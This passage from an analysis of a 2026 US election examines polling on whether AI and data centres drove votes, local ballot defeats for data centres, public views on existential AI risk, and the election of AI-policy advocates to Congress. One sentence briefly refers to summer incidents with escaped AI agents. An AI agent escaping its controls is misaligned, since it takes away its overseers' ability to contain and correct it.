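In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, but a voter could call several issues major. The share is much smaller when pollsters ask for only one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that 3% of respondents in NBC's October poll named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, while the cost of living came first. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

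Reason argues that the 3% is misleadingly low because people dislike data centres mainly for raising electricity prices, so some of that anger is counted under the cost of living. This is plausible, but it makes the election less about AI. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to attack.

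The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because they were only about data centres. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Newsweek's panel that there was little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But opposition to data centres over water and power bills does not show support for testing frontier models.

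Evidence is mixed on how much the public worries about catastrophic risk. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. It found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after jobs and human relationships. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by September 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The summer's incidents with escaped AI agents may have changed some minds. People may also believe that AI might kill everyone but still vote on other issues, such as their electricity bills.

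Whatever decided the races, the new Congress will include people the advocates strongly wanted elected. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October, won the Senate race in Michigan. Politicians may also decide that the industry's money does them more harm than good, even if the evidence for that is poor. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the Democrats who won have little consensus on AI, as Irwin and colleagues point out, and many of them first have to address their voters' concerns about electricity prices and jobs.
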